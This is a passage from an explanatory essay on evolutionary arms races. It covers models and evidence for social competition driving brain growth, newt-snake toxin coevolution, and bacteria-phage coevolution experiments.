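In the saturation phase, growth stops. Gavrilets and Vose attribute this to the survival penalty of large brains. Their results support this explanation for learning ability, which settled at an intermediate level, but capacity generally kept rising until it was close to the program's maximum. Populations with a higher maximum did evolve more capacity, but the survival formula depends on capacity divided by its maximum (c/c_max), so raising the maximum also reduces the penalty for each unit of capacity. The simulations therefore do not show where capacity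 would stop if it had no maximum and the penalty per unit stayed fixed.

Gavrilets and Vose also varied how much winning was worth. These averages come from populations of about 150 with a maximum capacity of 64, measured 8,000 generations after the explosion:

| Mates of a male who wins every contest | Learning ability | Cerebral capacity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.36 | 57.0 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 54.5 |
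| 5 | 0.30 | 47.5 |

Cutting the prize to a quarter of its size lowered capacity by only a sixth, though the highest capacity was near the ceiling, which may have kept it from rising further. Gavrilets and Vose suggest that mental abilities may decline in modern societies, where social success brings fewer extra children. Their warning against applying the model directly to real human history and society seems sounder than this prediction.

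In the model, the memes in circulation became simpler during the explosion, which does not fit the usual picture of an arms race between ever more cunning competitors. Complex memes helped males have more children over generations, but simple memes spread faster from one male to another within a lifetime and crowded the complex ones out. Brains still grew, because males who knew more memes won more contests. The average number of memes per male rose almost exactly in step with average capacity (a correlation of 0.995). The model adds up the value of a male's memes, so he cannot combine several simple ones into a complicated plan.

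The time scale is plausible but does not match the fossil record closely. Gavrilets and Vose conclude that considerable mental abilities can evolve in 10,000 to 20,000 generations, or 200,000 to 400,000 years at 20 years per generation, so there was easily enough time for such a race. But they have in mind a long wait followed by a burst of brain growth lasting a couple of hundred thousand years, whereas Flinn and colleagues describe a rapid but continuous increase over a much longer period.

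Gavrilets and Vose left out several things that could change the timing of the explosion. Their model has no harmful memes, for example, and males copy one another regardless of success. They expect harmful memes would delay the explosion and copying successful males would speed it up. They also left out competition between females, so daughters in the model inherit the drawbacks of a large brain without its benefits.

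### Neurons and the prisoner's dilemma

Gavrilets and Vose assumed that a male with more memes wins more often. McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, did not assume that a larger brain would help. In their model, each individual is a small neural network that repeatedly plays one of two games, in which each player cooperates or defects.

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players get 6 points if they cooperate and 2 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 7 and the cooperator 1. Defecting scores higher in any single round, whatever the other player does, so cooperation should disappear unless players respond to past behaviour. In the snowdrift game, the players are like two drivers stuck behind a snowdrift. Each would prefer the other to dig, but would rather dig alone than stay stuck. Two cooperators get 5 each and two defectors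 1 each, while a lone defector gets 8 and a lone cooperator 2. Some cooperation survives even in single encounters, at a level of 23% in the simulations.

A network receives both players' scores from the previous round and produces a probability of cooperating in the next. Between input and output, it can have up to ten neurons that compute and up to ten that act as memory by storing earlier states. A network with none of these repeats its first move every round. Mutations add and remove neurons and change the strength of connections. In each generation, 50 individuals all play one another. An individual's fitness is its average score minus a penalty for its neurons, and fitter individuals are more likely to reproduce. McNally and colleagues ran each game ten times, for 50,000 generations each time, producing about 50 million networks in all.

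The networks evolved variants of well-known strategies. Many resembled tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, but retaliated only after two or more defections. Others resembled Pavlov, which repeats its last move if that move paid well, and some of these learned to stop cooperating with a player who always defected. Some networks were false cooperators, which cooperated on the first move and then defected.

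McNally and colleagues measured selection for larger brains by calculating the covariance between fitness and number of neurons in each generation. Selection for larger networks was strongest when cooperation was rising above its single-encounter level, which was near zero in the prisoner's dilemma and about 23% in the snowdrift game. A network gains little from recognising cooperators when the other players always defect, but in a mixed population it can cooperate with those who cooperate in return and refuse the rest.

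As discriminating networks spread, cooperation became so common that networks which always cooperated could do well too, without the fitness penalty for extra neurons. Defectors and less cooperative conditional strategies could easily exploit these networks, so cooperation fell and the cycle could begin again. Larger networks made the swings more extreme, and in the prisoner's dilemma they were associated with somewhat less cooperation on average.

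McNally and colleagues also found signs of an arms race. In the snowdrift game, selection for more neurons was stronger when tit-for-tat-like and Pavlov-like networks were more common, with rank correlations of 0.20 and 0.24. In the prisoner's dilemma, the correlations were 0.55 and 0.32 when at least half of all moves were cooperative, but slightly negative when cooperation was rarer. They argue that when some networks use complex strategies, others need complex strategies to beat them.

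These figures measure the strength of selection at a given time, not lasting growth. The pressure for larger networks rose and fell with cooperation, which looks more like fluctuating selection than steady escalation. The simulation also limited networks to 20 of these neurons and gave each population one kind of choice for the whole run. McNally and colleagues suggest that intelligence might keep growing if it made new social behaviour possible, such as choosing partners or judging others by reputation. That would be a better route to open-ended change, but their simulation does not include it.

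### Why cooperation attracts liars

Pretending to cooperate is a simple form of deception. *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* (McNally and Jackson, 2013) uses a mathematical model to show why careful cooperators might encourage it. A cooperator gives up an amount c to give a partner a benefit b, and tries to help only other cooperators. Honest defectors never help and don't hide it. Deceivers never help either, but give up an amount d to hide it. Cooperators mistakenly help honest defectors in a share s of encounters. They can make the same mistake with deceivers, and they also fail to see through the deception with probability q, so they help deceivers in a share q + s − qs of encounters.

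With b = 1.5, c = 0.5 and s = 0.2, everyone in a population of cooperators earns 1 per round. If deception works 80% of the time, a rare deceiver gets help in 84% of encounters and earns 1.26 − d. As long as d is below 0.26, deceivers do better than cooperators and replace them. Once there is nobody left to deceive, honest defectors do better than deceivers because they don't lose d by lying, and they take over in turn. If deception works only half the time, a rare deceiver earns 0.9 − d and cannot spread.

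Deceivers can persist only if deception works less well as it becomes more common. McNally and Jackson try the simplest version, in which q equals the share of non-deceivers in the population. With the values above and d = 0.1, the population settles at half cooperators and half deceivers. Both earn 0.35, about a third of what they would earn if everyone cooperated, while an honest defector would earn 0.15.

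McNally and Jackson justify the falling success rate by suggesting that cooperators learn to spot lies as they meet more of them. The model therefore assumes one side of an arms race. None of the three strategies becomes cleverer, so the model explains why there would be pressure to deceive and to detect deceit, but not how much intelligence this pressure would produce.

McNally and Jackson also looked for the predicted link in 24 primate species. A species scored one point each for forming coalitions, sharing food and caring for others' young. Species with higher scores had more recorded cases of deception, even after adjusting for the relative size of the neocortex (the brain's outer layer) and for how much each species had been studied. Most of the records are anecdotes from observers, and McNally and Jackson call the result initial support rather than a firm test.

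### What the models leave open

These models show that social competition can favour larger brains or better deception without any change in climate, food or predators. Gavrilets and Vose say they aimed to check whether the argument is plausible and on what time scale, not to prove that this is what happened. All the models assume that social success leads to more offspring. The modellers also chose the penalties for larger brains and for lying instead of measuring them, and those penalties help determine whether a race starts and where it stops. No individual in the models has to find food or make a tool, so the models cannot show whether social problems were more important than practical ones.

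Another problem is that the explanation also seems to fit chimpanzees, which have not had a cognitive explosion. Male chimpanzees compete for mates, and chimpanzees learn from one another. If an explosion takes only 5,000 to 25,000 generations to begin, chimpanzees have had ample time for one. Gavrilets and Vose do not try to explain why it happened only in the human line. Something else must have held other apes back or given human ancestors a start. One possibility is Alexander's idea that humans had first escaped many of the ordinary dangers of nature.

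## Human brains: what the tests of the social explanation found

If social life enlarged primate brains, species with more demanding social lives should have larger brains. For a long time the evidence seemed to support this. Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021), in *Why big brains?*, cite studies that link brain size in primates to the size of a species' groups, how often its members deceive one another and how many partners they groom. But these correlations do not show which came first. Large groups may have selected for large brains, or brains may have grown large for another reason, such as finding fruit, and then made larger groups possible and been useful for deception.

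### Group size against diet

In separate 2017 studies, DeCasien and colleagues and Powell and colleagues found that diet and other ecological factors predicted primate brain size better than social factors did. Fruit-eaters, for example, tend to have larger brains than leaf-eaters. Fruit provides more energy than leaves, and an animal has to remember where and when to find it.

Dunbar and Shultz replied that these studies had tested constraints on brain size, not the selection pressures behind it. Dunbar (2026) repeats the point in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*. A rich diet may supply the energy for a large brain without being the reason an animal needs one. Diet would then predict brain size even if the brain's main function was dealing with companions. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that the social explanation is right. Fruit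 may both supply the energy for a large brain and make one useful, and a correlation between diet and brain size cannot separate these effects.

Chambers and colleagues ran a broader comparison of 83 primate and 85 carnivore species. They took account of body mass and of the species' family tree, since close relatives resemble one another by descent and so do not count as independent evidence. They then scored statistical models by how well they fitted the data, with a penalty for each extra variable. Lower scores are better, and a gap of more than 6 is strong evidence for the lower-scoring model. These are the best scores for primates, which are comparable only within a column:

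| Variables in the model | Whole brain (83 species) | Neocortex (52) | Cerebellum (49) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social | −184.2 | 36.4 | 26.6 |
| Ecological | −190.8 | 20.0 | 0.3 |
| Social and ecological | −192.1 | 23.0 | 3.1 |
| Life history, such as weaning age | −201.2 | −9.5 | −17.4 |
| Best combination | −208.5 | −17.5 | −25.9 |

The best model of whole-brain size included group size, which Chambers and colleagues count as support for the social brain hypothesis. This support is weak, because a model with no social variables scored within two points of the best one. The estimated effect is also small. With the other variables held constant, a group ten times larger goes with a brain about 10% larger. The best model for the neocortex, the part of the brain that the hypothesis emphasises, had no social variables.

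The ecological results were also mixed. Fruit-eaters and omnivores had a smaller neocortex, relative to the rest of the brain, than leaf-eaters did, which is the opposite of what one would expect if finding fruit takes more thought than finding leaves. In carnivores, the study found no support for the social brain hypothesis.

Dunbar found more support for the social explanation in a smaller dataset of 31 pairs of primate species. For each pair, Dunbar calculated how far the difference in brain size departed from what the difference in body size would predict. This measure rose with the difference in group size, with a correlation of 0.61. Deaner and Nunn had found no such link in the same brain data, but Dunbar used newer figures for group size. Dunbar also tested six possible causal orders for group size, brain size and body size. The only one with statistical support was that larger groups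 led to larger brains, which led to larger bodies. This result is suggestive, but this kind of test cannot rule out an unmeasured cause that affects all three.

Even if Dunbar is right, the result does not support the arms-race explanation. Brains that hold a group together can stop growing once the group is large enough to be safe, and group size is a poor measure of how hard its members compete.

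### Fish, monkeys and octopuses

Comparing close relatives removes some of the differences that complicate these studies. In *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes*, Ma, Bose and colleagues (2025) studied two populations of one cichlid species that shelters in shells on the floor of Lake Tanganyika. A fish had about six neighbours within 50 centimetres where shells were plentiful, but usually only its mate where they were scarce. The crowded fish interacted almost seven times as often but fed at about the same rate. In a separate sample of 43 fish from the two populations, those from the crowded one had brains about 17% larger at average body weight.

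This study is some of the better evidence that social life affects brain size, but it compared only one population of each kind, so another difference between the two places could be responsible. Fish brains also change with experience, so the difference may not be inherited. The interactions included fights, submission and friendly contact, so the study cannot show whether competition matters more than other social contact.

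*Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind*, by Schwob, Bettle and colleagues (2025), compares two species that live in similar groups and have brains of similar size. Rhesus macaques have steep hierarchies and intense aggression, while Barbary macaques are more tolerant. If competition sharpens social intelligence, rhesus macaques should be better than Barbary macaques at working out what others see, know and want.

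The experimenters tested 60 rhesus and 40 Barbary males. In one task, a person looked up and the monkey could follow their gaze. In another, a person watched a fruit go into one box and then reached into a different one. A monkey that keeps track of what others know should find this surprising and look longer. The third task similarly tested whether monkeys expect people to keep reaching for the same object.

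The two species did about equally well on each task. Of the monkeys that completed all three tasks, 12 of 34 Barbary macaques passed all three, as did 7 of 59 rhesus macaques. A monkey passed a task if it scored above zero, so about one in eight might pass all three by luck, roughly the rhesus macaques' rate. Two species are too few to settle the question, but the small difference favours the more tolerant species, the Barbary macaques.

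Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish show that large brains can evolve with little social life. Most live alone and die young, and many eat their own kind. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026) reports data on 79 species. Species living on or near the seafloor, where food is richer and more varied than in open water, had larger brains for their body size. Gregarious species did not have larger brains than solitary ones, and the estimated association between gregariousness and brain size was slightly negative.

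This does not rule out other kinds of arms race, since cephalopods have long hunted fish, hidden from them and competed with them for food. It also provides little evidence about primates. Basava and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found a positive link between sociality and cognition overall, based mostly on studies of mammals and birds.

### A model that counts energy

In *Sizing up human brain evolution*, the anthropologist McElreath doubts that correlations of this kind can explain brain growth. Nobody would work out how a racing car is designed by plotting engine size against the weight and shape of different cars. A better method is to use physical laws to predict which combinations of engine and body would work. González-Forero and Gardner took a similar approach to the human brain in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (2018).

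Their model follows females, who divide their energy between the brain, reproductive tissue and the rest of the body. Brains cost energy but allow an individual to learn skills, and skills bring in more energy. Selection acts on how much energy goes to each tissue at each age. Individuals face four kinds of challenge in getting energy:

- Ecological: one individual against nature, for example finding food alone.
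- Cooperative: two partners against nature.
- Between individuals: one against another.
- Between groups: two partners against two others.

The chance of success is c/(c + d), where c is the individual's competence and d is the difficulty of the challenge. In the version that best fits modern humans, an individual with skill x has competence e^(γx), where γ measures how much skill helps. In an ecological challenge, d is a constant, α. In a contest between individuals, d is the rival's competence, e^(γy), so the chance of winning is

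1/(1 + e^(−γ(x − y))).

The chance of beating a rival again follows the logistic curve and depends only on the difference in skill. The model measures skill in terabytes, with γ = 0.6 and α = 1.15, and predicts that an adult human has about 3.9 terabytes. Leaving aside help from mothers, that much skill raises the chance of success against nature from 47% to 90%. Between two equally skilled rivals, each has a 50% chance of winning, whether they have 3.9 terabytes each or none. Skill that everyone gains therefore helps them against nature but, as in the simple cost model, gives no one an advantage over rivals.

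González-Forero and Gardner tried different mixtures of the four challenges and compared the predicted adult brain and body with those of real women. The best-fitting mixture was about 60% ecological challenges, 30% cooperative and 10% between groups, with none between individuals. With that mixture, the predicted brain weighed 1.28 kg, compared with an observed 1.31 kg.

These percentages describe the mix of challenges people face, not how much each type contributed to brain growth. In this mixture, cooperation and competition between groups both made brains smaller, because partners could rely on each other's skills and manage with smaller brains of their own. Ecological challenges alone produced brains and bodies of about Neanderthal size, somewhat larger than those of modern humans.

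### Why the model's arms races failed

Competition between individuals enlarged brains in some versions of the model. But it also made energy harder to get, so bodies shrank, leaving brains too large and bodies too small for humans. When this competition was more common, the best strategy could be to grow no brain and reproduce early.

Competition between groups, combined with a lot of cooperation, led to arms races in brain size. In some, brain size rose and fell in cycles. Others collapsed until individuals put nothing into their brains. Against large-brained competitors, extra skill brought in less energy than it required.

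This is the most direct evidence against a competitive race as the main cause of human brain growth, but several features of the method weaken it:

- The cycles are steps in a calculation, not generations. The program finds the best response to one population, then the best response to that, and so on until the answer stops changing.
- González-Forero and Gardner discarded any mixture for which the answer never settled. If human brains were the product of an unfinished race, this method could not have found it.
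- They used values for some uncertain quantities, such as how hard it is to get food, that already gave a good match to human growth with ecological challenges alone. This gave the ecological explanation a head start.
- All the contests are about energy. Gavrilets and Vose's explosion came from males competing for mates, which a model of females leaves out.

McElreath adds that some predictions depend heavily on details such as how skill translates into reproduction, and that there are few measurements of how fast skills grow with age. The model also applies only to humans, so it does not show why brains grew in other species. McElreath still considers ecology the "clear winner" in the analysis and thinks the method is a large advance on correlations.

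### Brain growth without direct selection

The 2018 model calculated the end points of evolution. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) used the same assumptions about energy and skill but followed evolution step by step. Its model reproduced the approximate adult brain and body sizes of seven human species and earlier relatives. On the modeled path to modern humans, adult brain mass increased from about 0.6 to 1.3 kg.

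In this model, a female's fertility depends on her number of mature ovarian follicles, the structures that release eggs, and her chance of surviving each year is fixed. Selection therefore acts directly on follicles and on nothing else. The change in brain size at a given age is

change = m × (L₁S₁ + L₂S₂ + …),

where m reflects the supply of mutations and Sⱼ is the strength of selection on follicle number at age j. Lⱼ measures how far inherited changes in brain size go together with changes in follicle number at that age, including the effects of social partners on development. If every L is zero, the brain does not evolve. In the model, L was mostly negative for follicles early in life and positive for follicles later on. Putting energy into a brain delays reproduction, but the skills it supports later bring in enough energy for higher fertility.

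González-Forero concludes that the brain grew because of how development links it to late fertility, not because selection directly favoured larger brains. The lack of direct selection follows from the model's assumption that only follicles directly affect fitness. A larger brain still helped its owner have more offspring by bringing in energy, and when González-Forero included such indirect effects, selection at first favoured larger brains at every age. The model therefore shows that larger brains can evolve without any reward for outwitting others, but not that the brain was a useless by-product.

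The outcome depended on the ancestral traits from which evolution started. With the mixture of challenges that best fits modern humans, one set of ancestral traits led to individuals with no brain, while ecological challenges alone led to larger brains from the same start. For brains to reach human size, González-Forero also had to change the conditions by imposing more ecological challenges, fewer cooperative ones and returns to learning that diminished more slowly. The model predicts that children grow more slowly than they really do, and González-Forero says that it illustrates why human brains could have evolved, not why they did.

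### Culture as a different kind of runaway

Both models require learning to remain useful as a young person's skills grow. Culture could make this possible, because a child who can learn from others has much more to learn than one who must discover everything alone. Neither model includes culture explicitly, but others do, and in some of those, brain growth leads to further brain growth without an arms race.

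*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) proposes that brains evolved to store and manage useful knowledge of any kind, from finding water to making alliances. In the paper's simulation, an individual's knowledge cannot exceed its brain size. A larger brain raises the risk of dying before reproducing, and knowledge lowers it. With no knowledge, an individual with a brain of size 50 has a 25% risk, and one with a brain of size 100 is certain to die. Individuals learn by themselves, from a parent or, during a longer childhood, from other adults. Groups with more knowledge can support more people.

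Under some conditions, this produces a loop. Larger brains hold more knowledge, which supports larger groups, which give the young more to learn from. Selection then favours better social learning, longer childhoods and still larger brains. Muthukrishna and colleagues say the runaway growth they describe does not come from a Machiavellian race or from competition for mates.

Strong competition to reproduce could prevent the runaway. When the most knowledgeable individuals had most of the children, brains grew quickly at first, but the population lost the variety that social learning needs and was more likely to die out. In Gavrilets and Vose's model, by contrast, larger rewards for winners led to larger brains. The cultural explanation also accounts for the mixed comparative results, since both a rich habitat and a large group can make knowledge more valuable. But this flexibility makes it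 harder to refute. Its model predicts a weak, absent or even negative link between brain size and sociality in animals that learn alone, and many results would fit that prediction.

*Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* (Markov and Markov, 2020) examined what happens when culture consists mainly of tricks for taking a larger share of the group's food. Individuals can copy tricks from one another, but children with larger brains take more resources to raise. Once a useful trick appears, larger memories become worthwhile and brains start to grow. That growth later stops and partly reverses, even though the tricks as a whole keep getting more effective.

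Growth stops because filling a large memory takes time, so extra space becomes less and less useful within a lifetime. Simple tricks also spread more easily than complicated ones, as in Gavrilets and Vose's model, and need less space. When groups competed with one another, brains stayed even smaller, because the tricks didn't help the group and larger brains slowed its reproduction. Markov and Markov found that runaway growth was more likely when some skills helped the individual and others helped the whole group. But their simulated skills could not build on earlier ones, so their results may underestimate how long real culture could keep brains growing.

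In 2015 Sergey Gavrilets, who had worked on the Machiavellian model, proposed a more cooperative kind of arms race. As Muthukrishna and colleagues summarise it, competition between groups can select for the ability to collaborate, and ecological pressures then reinforce it. In González-Forero and Gardner's model, cooperation reduced brain size, but people in that model cooperate by pooling general skills, so each can save effort by relying on the other. If working together is a demanding skill, a partner who saves effort may be less able to benefit from a clever one.

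### How much is left for a competitive race

An arms race may have contributed to human brain growth, but the evidence that it was the main cause is weak. Competition between individuals has the least support. Competition between coalitions, which Alexander emphasised, remains more plausible because it can favour skills that also help a group find food or defend itself.

One argument for the cultural explanation does not depend on any particular model. A trick for outwitting rivals loses much of its value once everyone knows it, while a better way to cook roots still provides food when the whole group uses it. The cultural explanation also suggests why chimpanzees have not had the same brain growth, even though they compete and learn from one another. Accurate copying and a large enough store of knowledge to copy may have been much rarer than rivalry.

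The two explanations overlap. Markov and Markov point out that culture drove Gavrilets and Vose's explosion, since males needed larger brains only because there were more tricks to copy.

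## Newts and snakes, bacteria and viruses: how natural arms races run

Arms races between natural enemies are easier to study than rivalry in human evolution. Biologists can measure both sides and, with microbes, watch them evolve for hundreds of generations, whereas nobody can rerun human evolution without the rivalry. Races between natural enemies have had four main outcomes: both sides escalate, one side escapes, selection favors different types at different times, or one side goes extinct.

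### A poison and a mutated channel

Rough-skinned newts and their relatives in western North America carry a poison called tetrodotoxin in their skin. Nerves and muscles send signals by letting sodium into their cells through protein channels. Tetrodotoxin plugs the mouths of these channels, so an animal that swallows enough of it is paralysed and dies. A single newt can hold up to 14 milligrams, enough to kill 10 to 20 people, according to *Phenotypic Mismatches Reveal Escape from Arms-Race Coevolution* (Hanifin, Brodie and Brodie, 2008). Yet in some places the common garter snake eats these newts whole.

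The snakes survive because mutations in the sodium channel of their muscles make the poison bind to it less well. In *Large‐effect mutations generate trade‐off between predatory and locomotor ability* (2018), Hague, Toledo and colleagues put three versions of the snake channel into frog eggs and measured the concentration of poison that blocked half the channels. It was 50 nanomolar for the ancestral version, 65 for a version with one changed amino acid (a building block of proteins), and 13,000 for a Californian version with four changes, 260 times the ancestral figure.

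Researchers measure a live snake's resistance to the poison as the dose that halves its speed. To find that dose, they time the snake on a racetrack, inject it and time it again.

### Ten mismatches in 28 places

Hanifin and colleagues combined racetrack results from 2,449 snakes with measurements of the poison in 383 newts. The animals came from 28 places between British Columbia and southern California. Where newts were more toxic, snakes were generally more resistant (a rank correlation of 0.71), as one would expect from a closely matched arms race.

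But a correlation does not show whether the two species still put pressure on each other, so Hanifin and colleagues estimated how fast an average adult female snake in each place could crawl after eating a local newt. If the snake's speed falls below 15% of normal, the newt disables or kills it and escapes. If its speed stays above 85%, the snake is unharmed and the newt dies. Where all the local newts are harmless to the local snakes, a slightly more toxic newt dies like the rest and a slightly more resistant snake gains nothing. The two species then stop exerting selection on each other, much as selection for speed fades in McLean and colleagues' model when one species is far ahead.

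Ten of the 28 places were mismatched in this way, and the snakes were ahead in all ten. None of the places had newts too toxic for the local snakes to eat.

Snakes seem to have won the race in only four of the ten places. There the newts were moderately to highly toxic, and the snakes were the most resistant ever found. Hanifin and colleagues think both sides escalated until the snakes became so resistant that they escaped the race. In the other six, the newts had little or no poison, and the snakes had roughly the same low resistance as their ancestors. A race probably never started there, although an old one may have died down.

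The four cases of escape are not fully independent either. They involve two related groups of snakes, so escape may have evolved only once or twice. At some sites the researchers tested as few as two newts, so they could have missed an unusually toxic one.

### Why the predator got ahead

According to the life-dinner principle, selection acts harder on prey than on predators, so the newts should be ahead. One explanation for the opposite result is that newts can kill the snakes that eat them. A fox that fails to catch a rabbit goes hungry, but a snake without resistance that swallows a highly toxic newt may die, so selection on the snake can be at least as strong as selection on the newt.

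The other explanation is genetic. A few mutations in one gene can make a snake far more resistant, and a mutation with such a large effect can spread through a population quickly. Nobody knows which genes newts would need to change to become more toxic, but evolving greater toxicity is probably harder than evolving resistance. Making saxitoxin, a similar poison, involves up to 26 genes. If toxicity rises in many small steps and resistance in a few large ones, a snake population can become resistant enough to eat the newts safely before the newts evolve greater toxicity.

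Hanifin and colleagues attributed the extreme resistance of one Californian population to a single changed amino acid. The later work on four changes suggests that the resistance evolved in several steps, the first of which made little difference to the channel. The escape may therefore have been less sudden than it looked, though all four changes are in one gene.

This simplicity also limits how far the case generalises. *The Genetic Architecture of Venom Resistance* (2026) points out that the newt-snake race involves a single toxin and a few channels, whereas most traits that matter in contests between species depend on many genes. A predator that needed dozens of small changes might not be able to escape the race quickly.

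### What resistance costs the snake

The part of the channel that binds the poison also helps to carry the muscle's electrical signals, so changing it can weaken the muscle. Hague, Toledo and colleagues measured how fast newborn snakes that had never met a newt could crawl. Among 77 from California, those with two copies of the most resistant version were slower than those with the ancestral channel. Among 95 from the Pacific Northwest, where the resistant versions have fewer changes, they found no difference in speed. Resistance seems to start slowing the snakes late in the arms race, when it becomes extreme.

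del Carlo, Reimche and colleagues (2023), in *Coevolution with toxic prey produces functional trade-offs in sodium channels*, looked for the cause in two garter snake species that had evolved resistance separately. They copied each species' mutations into a rat channel and found that each open channel carried 29% less current in one case and 54% less in the other. Muscles taken from resistant snakes twitched with about a third of the normal force in the first species and a fifth in the second. The Californian mutations had also made the snake channel harder to open in the frog-egg experiment, but del Carlo and colleagues did not see this in the rat channel. The exact mechanism is therefore uncertain, but the weakness of the muscles is clear.

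No one has shown how much this reduces the number of offspring a snake has in the wild. Crawling speed affects survival in some garter snake populations, since birds and mammals hunt them. If the effect on offspring is substantial, snakes that have escaped the race have more resistance than is good for them, and selection should reduce it until the newts become dangerous again. Hanifin and colleagues found no sign of this. A population losing resistance should have more than it needs but less than the extreme, and they found no snakes like that in any of the mismatched places.

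### Are the newts racing too?

There is strong evidence that snakes have evolved in response to newts, but weaker evidence for the reverse, which an arms race also requires. Hague, Stokes and colleagues (2020), in *The geographic mosaic of arms race coevolution*, tested for both at nine places along 611 kilometres of the Pacific coast in Washington and Oregon. Newts and snakes were roughly matched at all nine.

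To see how closely populations were related, the researchers also examined more than a thousand genetic markers in the snakes and more than three thousand in the newts, leaving out any that seemed to be under selection. A single genetic gradient among the newt populations accounted for 81.5% of the variation in toxicity, and once the analysis included that gradient, the snakes' resistance explained no more of the variation. This counts against the idea that newts became toxic purely in response to local snakes, because their toxicity should then have followed the snakes' resistance, whatever the newts' ancestry.

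In the snakes, by contrast, newt toxicity accounted for about half of the variation in resistance to the poison. Resistance changed from low to high 310 kilometres from the main genetic divide among the snakes, so shared ancestry does not explain the change.

The simplest reading is that history and interbreeding largely determine how toxic newts are in a given place, and snakes adapt to whatever newts they find. But causes are hard to separate with only nine sites in a line, because relatedness, climate and toxicity all change from north to south. An arms race centred in one region could also produce the same gradient if its newts bred with their neighbours. Hague, Stokes and colleagues still credit an arms race for the extreme levels in central Oregon.

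Smithsonian Magazine reports research suggesting that bacteria on the newts' skin, rather than the newts themselves, may produce the poison. If so, a newt's toxicity depends partly on which bacteria it carries, and biologists would need to know how newts get those bacteria before they could say how newts respond to snakes.

### Testing enemies from different times

Researchers can store samples of bacteria and phages (viruses that infect bacteria) and revive them later, so they can test phages from one time against bacteria from another, which they can't do with newts and snakes. The phages in these experiments attach to a molecule on the surface of a bacterium, get their genes inside, multiply and burst the cell. A bacterium that changes or loses the molecule is resistant, but a phage that evolves to attach anyway can infect it again.

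In a time-shift test, experimenters pit one side against opponents from its past, present and future. In *Rapidly fluctuating environments constrain coevolutionary arms races by impeding selective sweeps* (2013), Harrison, Laine and colleagues moved a little of each culture to fresh broth every two days, which gave the bacteria about 7.5 generations between transfers. They then tested bacteria from one transfer against phages from four transfers earlier, the same transfer and four transfers later. For each test, they drew ten bacterial colonies across a line of phage on a plate. If a colony stopped growing at the line, the phage could infect it.

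These invented percentages show how to read the results. Each row gives the share of today's bacteria that phages from each period can infect:

| Type of coevolution | Past phages | Present phages | Future phages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Escalation | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Fluctuation, phages adapting faster | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Fluctuation, bacteria adapting faster | 80% | 50% | 80% |

Tests against only present enemies cannot tell the three races apart. Under escalation, later phages are better overall. Under fluctuating selection, phages become able to infect new hosts but lose the ability to infect old ones, like the learner that cycles from rock to paper to scissors. Fluctuating selection can still look like escalation in a short test, which may cover only the rising half of a cycle. *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* (2015) therefore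 recommends testing against enemies from several points in the past.

### Races that ended after one round

Most early experiments used a laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, and their arms races were very short. Koskella and Brockhurst (2014), in *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes*, count one cycle as bacteria evolving resistance and a phage then evolving to overcome it. The early races lasted between half a cycle and one and a half cycles, and each stopped when the bacteria evolved resistance that the phages could not overcome.

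In the 1980s Lenski and Levin explained this by an imbalance in the available mutations. Many mutations can make a bacterium resistant by breaking or removing the molecule that the phage uses. The phage then has to bind to an altered molecule or a different one, which few mutations allow. Dennehy (2012), in *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?*, reports their estimate that in one small culture vessel a suitable phage mutation would arise at a rate of 0.000016 per hour, an average wait of 62,500 hours, or just over seven years.

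Phages often still survived in these experiments, but Dennehy warns against taking their survival as evidence of a race, because phages can survive even if only the bacteria have evolved and the two sides have not coevolved. Bacteria growing in a film on the vessel wall can stay sensitive and feed a small phage population, while most of the bacteria in the liquid are resistant. When Schrag and Mittler prevented such films from forming by moving the culture to fresh vessels, the phages went extinct.

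*Phage therapy for Klebsiella pneumoniae* (2025) goes further, claiming that the costs of an arms race would very likely drive either the phage or the bacterium to extinction. This is too strong as a general rule. Other pairs have continued their arms races for much longer, including a marine cyanobacterium and its phage that went through at least four cycles in six months. Koskella and Brockhurst suggest that the early *E. coli* strain was a poor choice. It had spent decades in laboratories and had defects in the surface molecules that many phages attach to, and its phages had specialised on it.

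### From escalation to fluctuation

The best-studied long arms race is between the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a phage called Φ2. In 2002 Buckling and Rainey found that over time the bacteria came to resist a wider range of phages, and the phages came to infect a wider range of bacteria.

Hall and colleagues studied the same pair in 2011 and found that the escalation does not last. As Koskella and Brockhurst describe it, the race runs in one direction for the first 200 to 250 bacterial generations, with one mutation after another taking over the whole population. It then slows, and the ranges of both sides level off. After that, different types of bacteria and phage rise and fall in frequency. Phages adapt to whichever bacteria are common, which gives rare types an advantage until they become common.

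The main reason seems to be that greater resistance and infectivity have drawbacks. Resistant bacteria have altered surface molecules that do their normal job less well, and phages that can infect many hosts seem to grow more slowly. Some populations contained phages that could infect every bacterium tested, or bacteria that could resist every phage, so neither side had simply run out of useful mutations. But these types did not take over. In the simple model with such drawbacks, the race also ends, but both rivals then stop changing, whereas the bacteria and phages kept changing without becoming more capable overall.

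Jdeed, Kravchuk and Tikunova (2025), in *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics*, reviewed more than fifty articles and concluded that arms races between bacteria and phages are typically short-term. After a race ends, bacteria and phages can split into separate groups and begin a new race within each. The review also describes "leapfrog" races, in which old, rare lineages survive and later replace the dominant ones. Someone who tracked only the genes in such a race would see fluctuation, even though resistance and infectivity were still rising.

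### Stirring, food and other species

The same two species can escalate in one setting and fluctuate in another. In *Population mixing promotes arms race host–parasite coevolution* (2015), Gómez, Ashby and Buckling grew *P. fluorescens* and Φ2 for two weeks in undisturbed compost, in compost stirred daily, and in a continually shaken mixture of soil and water. Each treatment had six populations with phages.

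In the first two treatments, bacteria were most resistant to phages from their own time, which suggests fluctuating selection with the bacteria ahead of the phages. In the shaken mixture, later bacteria were more resistant and later phages more infectious, as in an arms race. Adding nutrients to unshaken soil increased the number of bacteria, but this alone did not produce an arms race.

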